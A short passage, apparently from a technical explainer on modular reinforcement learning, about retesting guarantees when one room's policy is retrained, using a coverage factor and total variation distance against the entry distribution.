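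If the designer retrains the room's own policy instead, guarantees that depend on where the bad states are may no longer hold, because the weak states may move from the corners to the middle of the doorway. The designer must then choose a new good subset or a new division of the entry set, and test again how often the previous room's policy lands there. The coverage factor and the total variation distance remain valid because they compare only the arrivals with D. With these measures, the designer needs to retest only the room whose policy changed.
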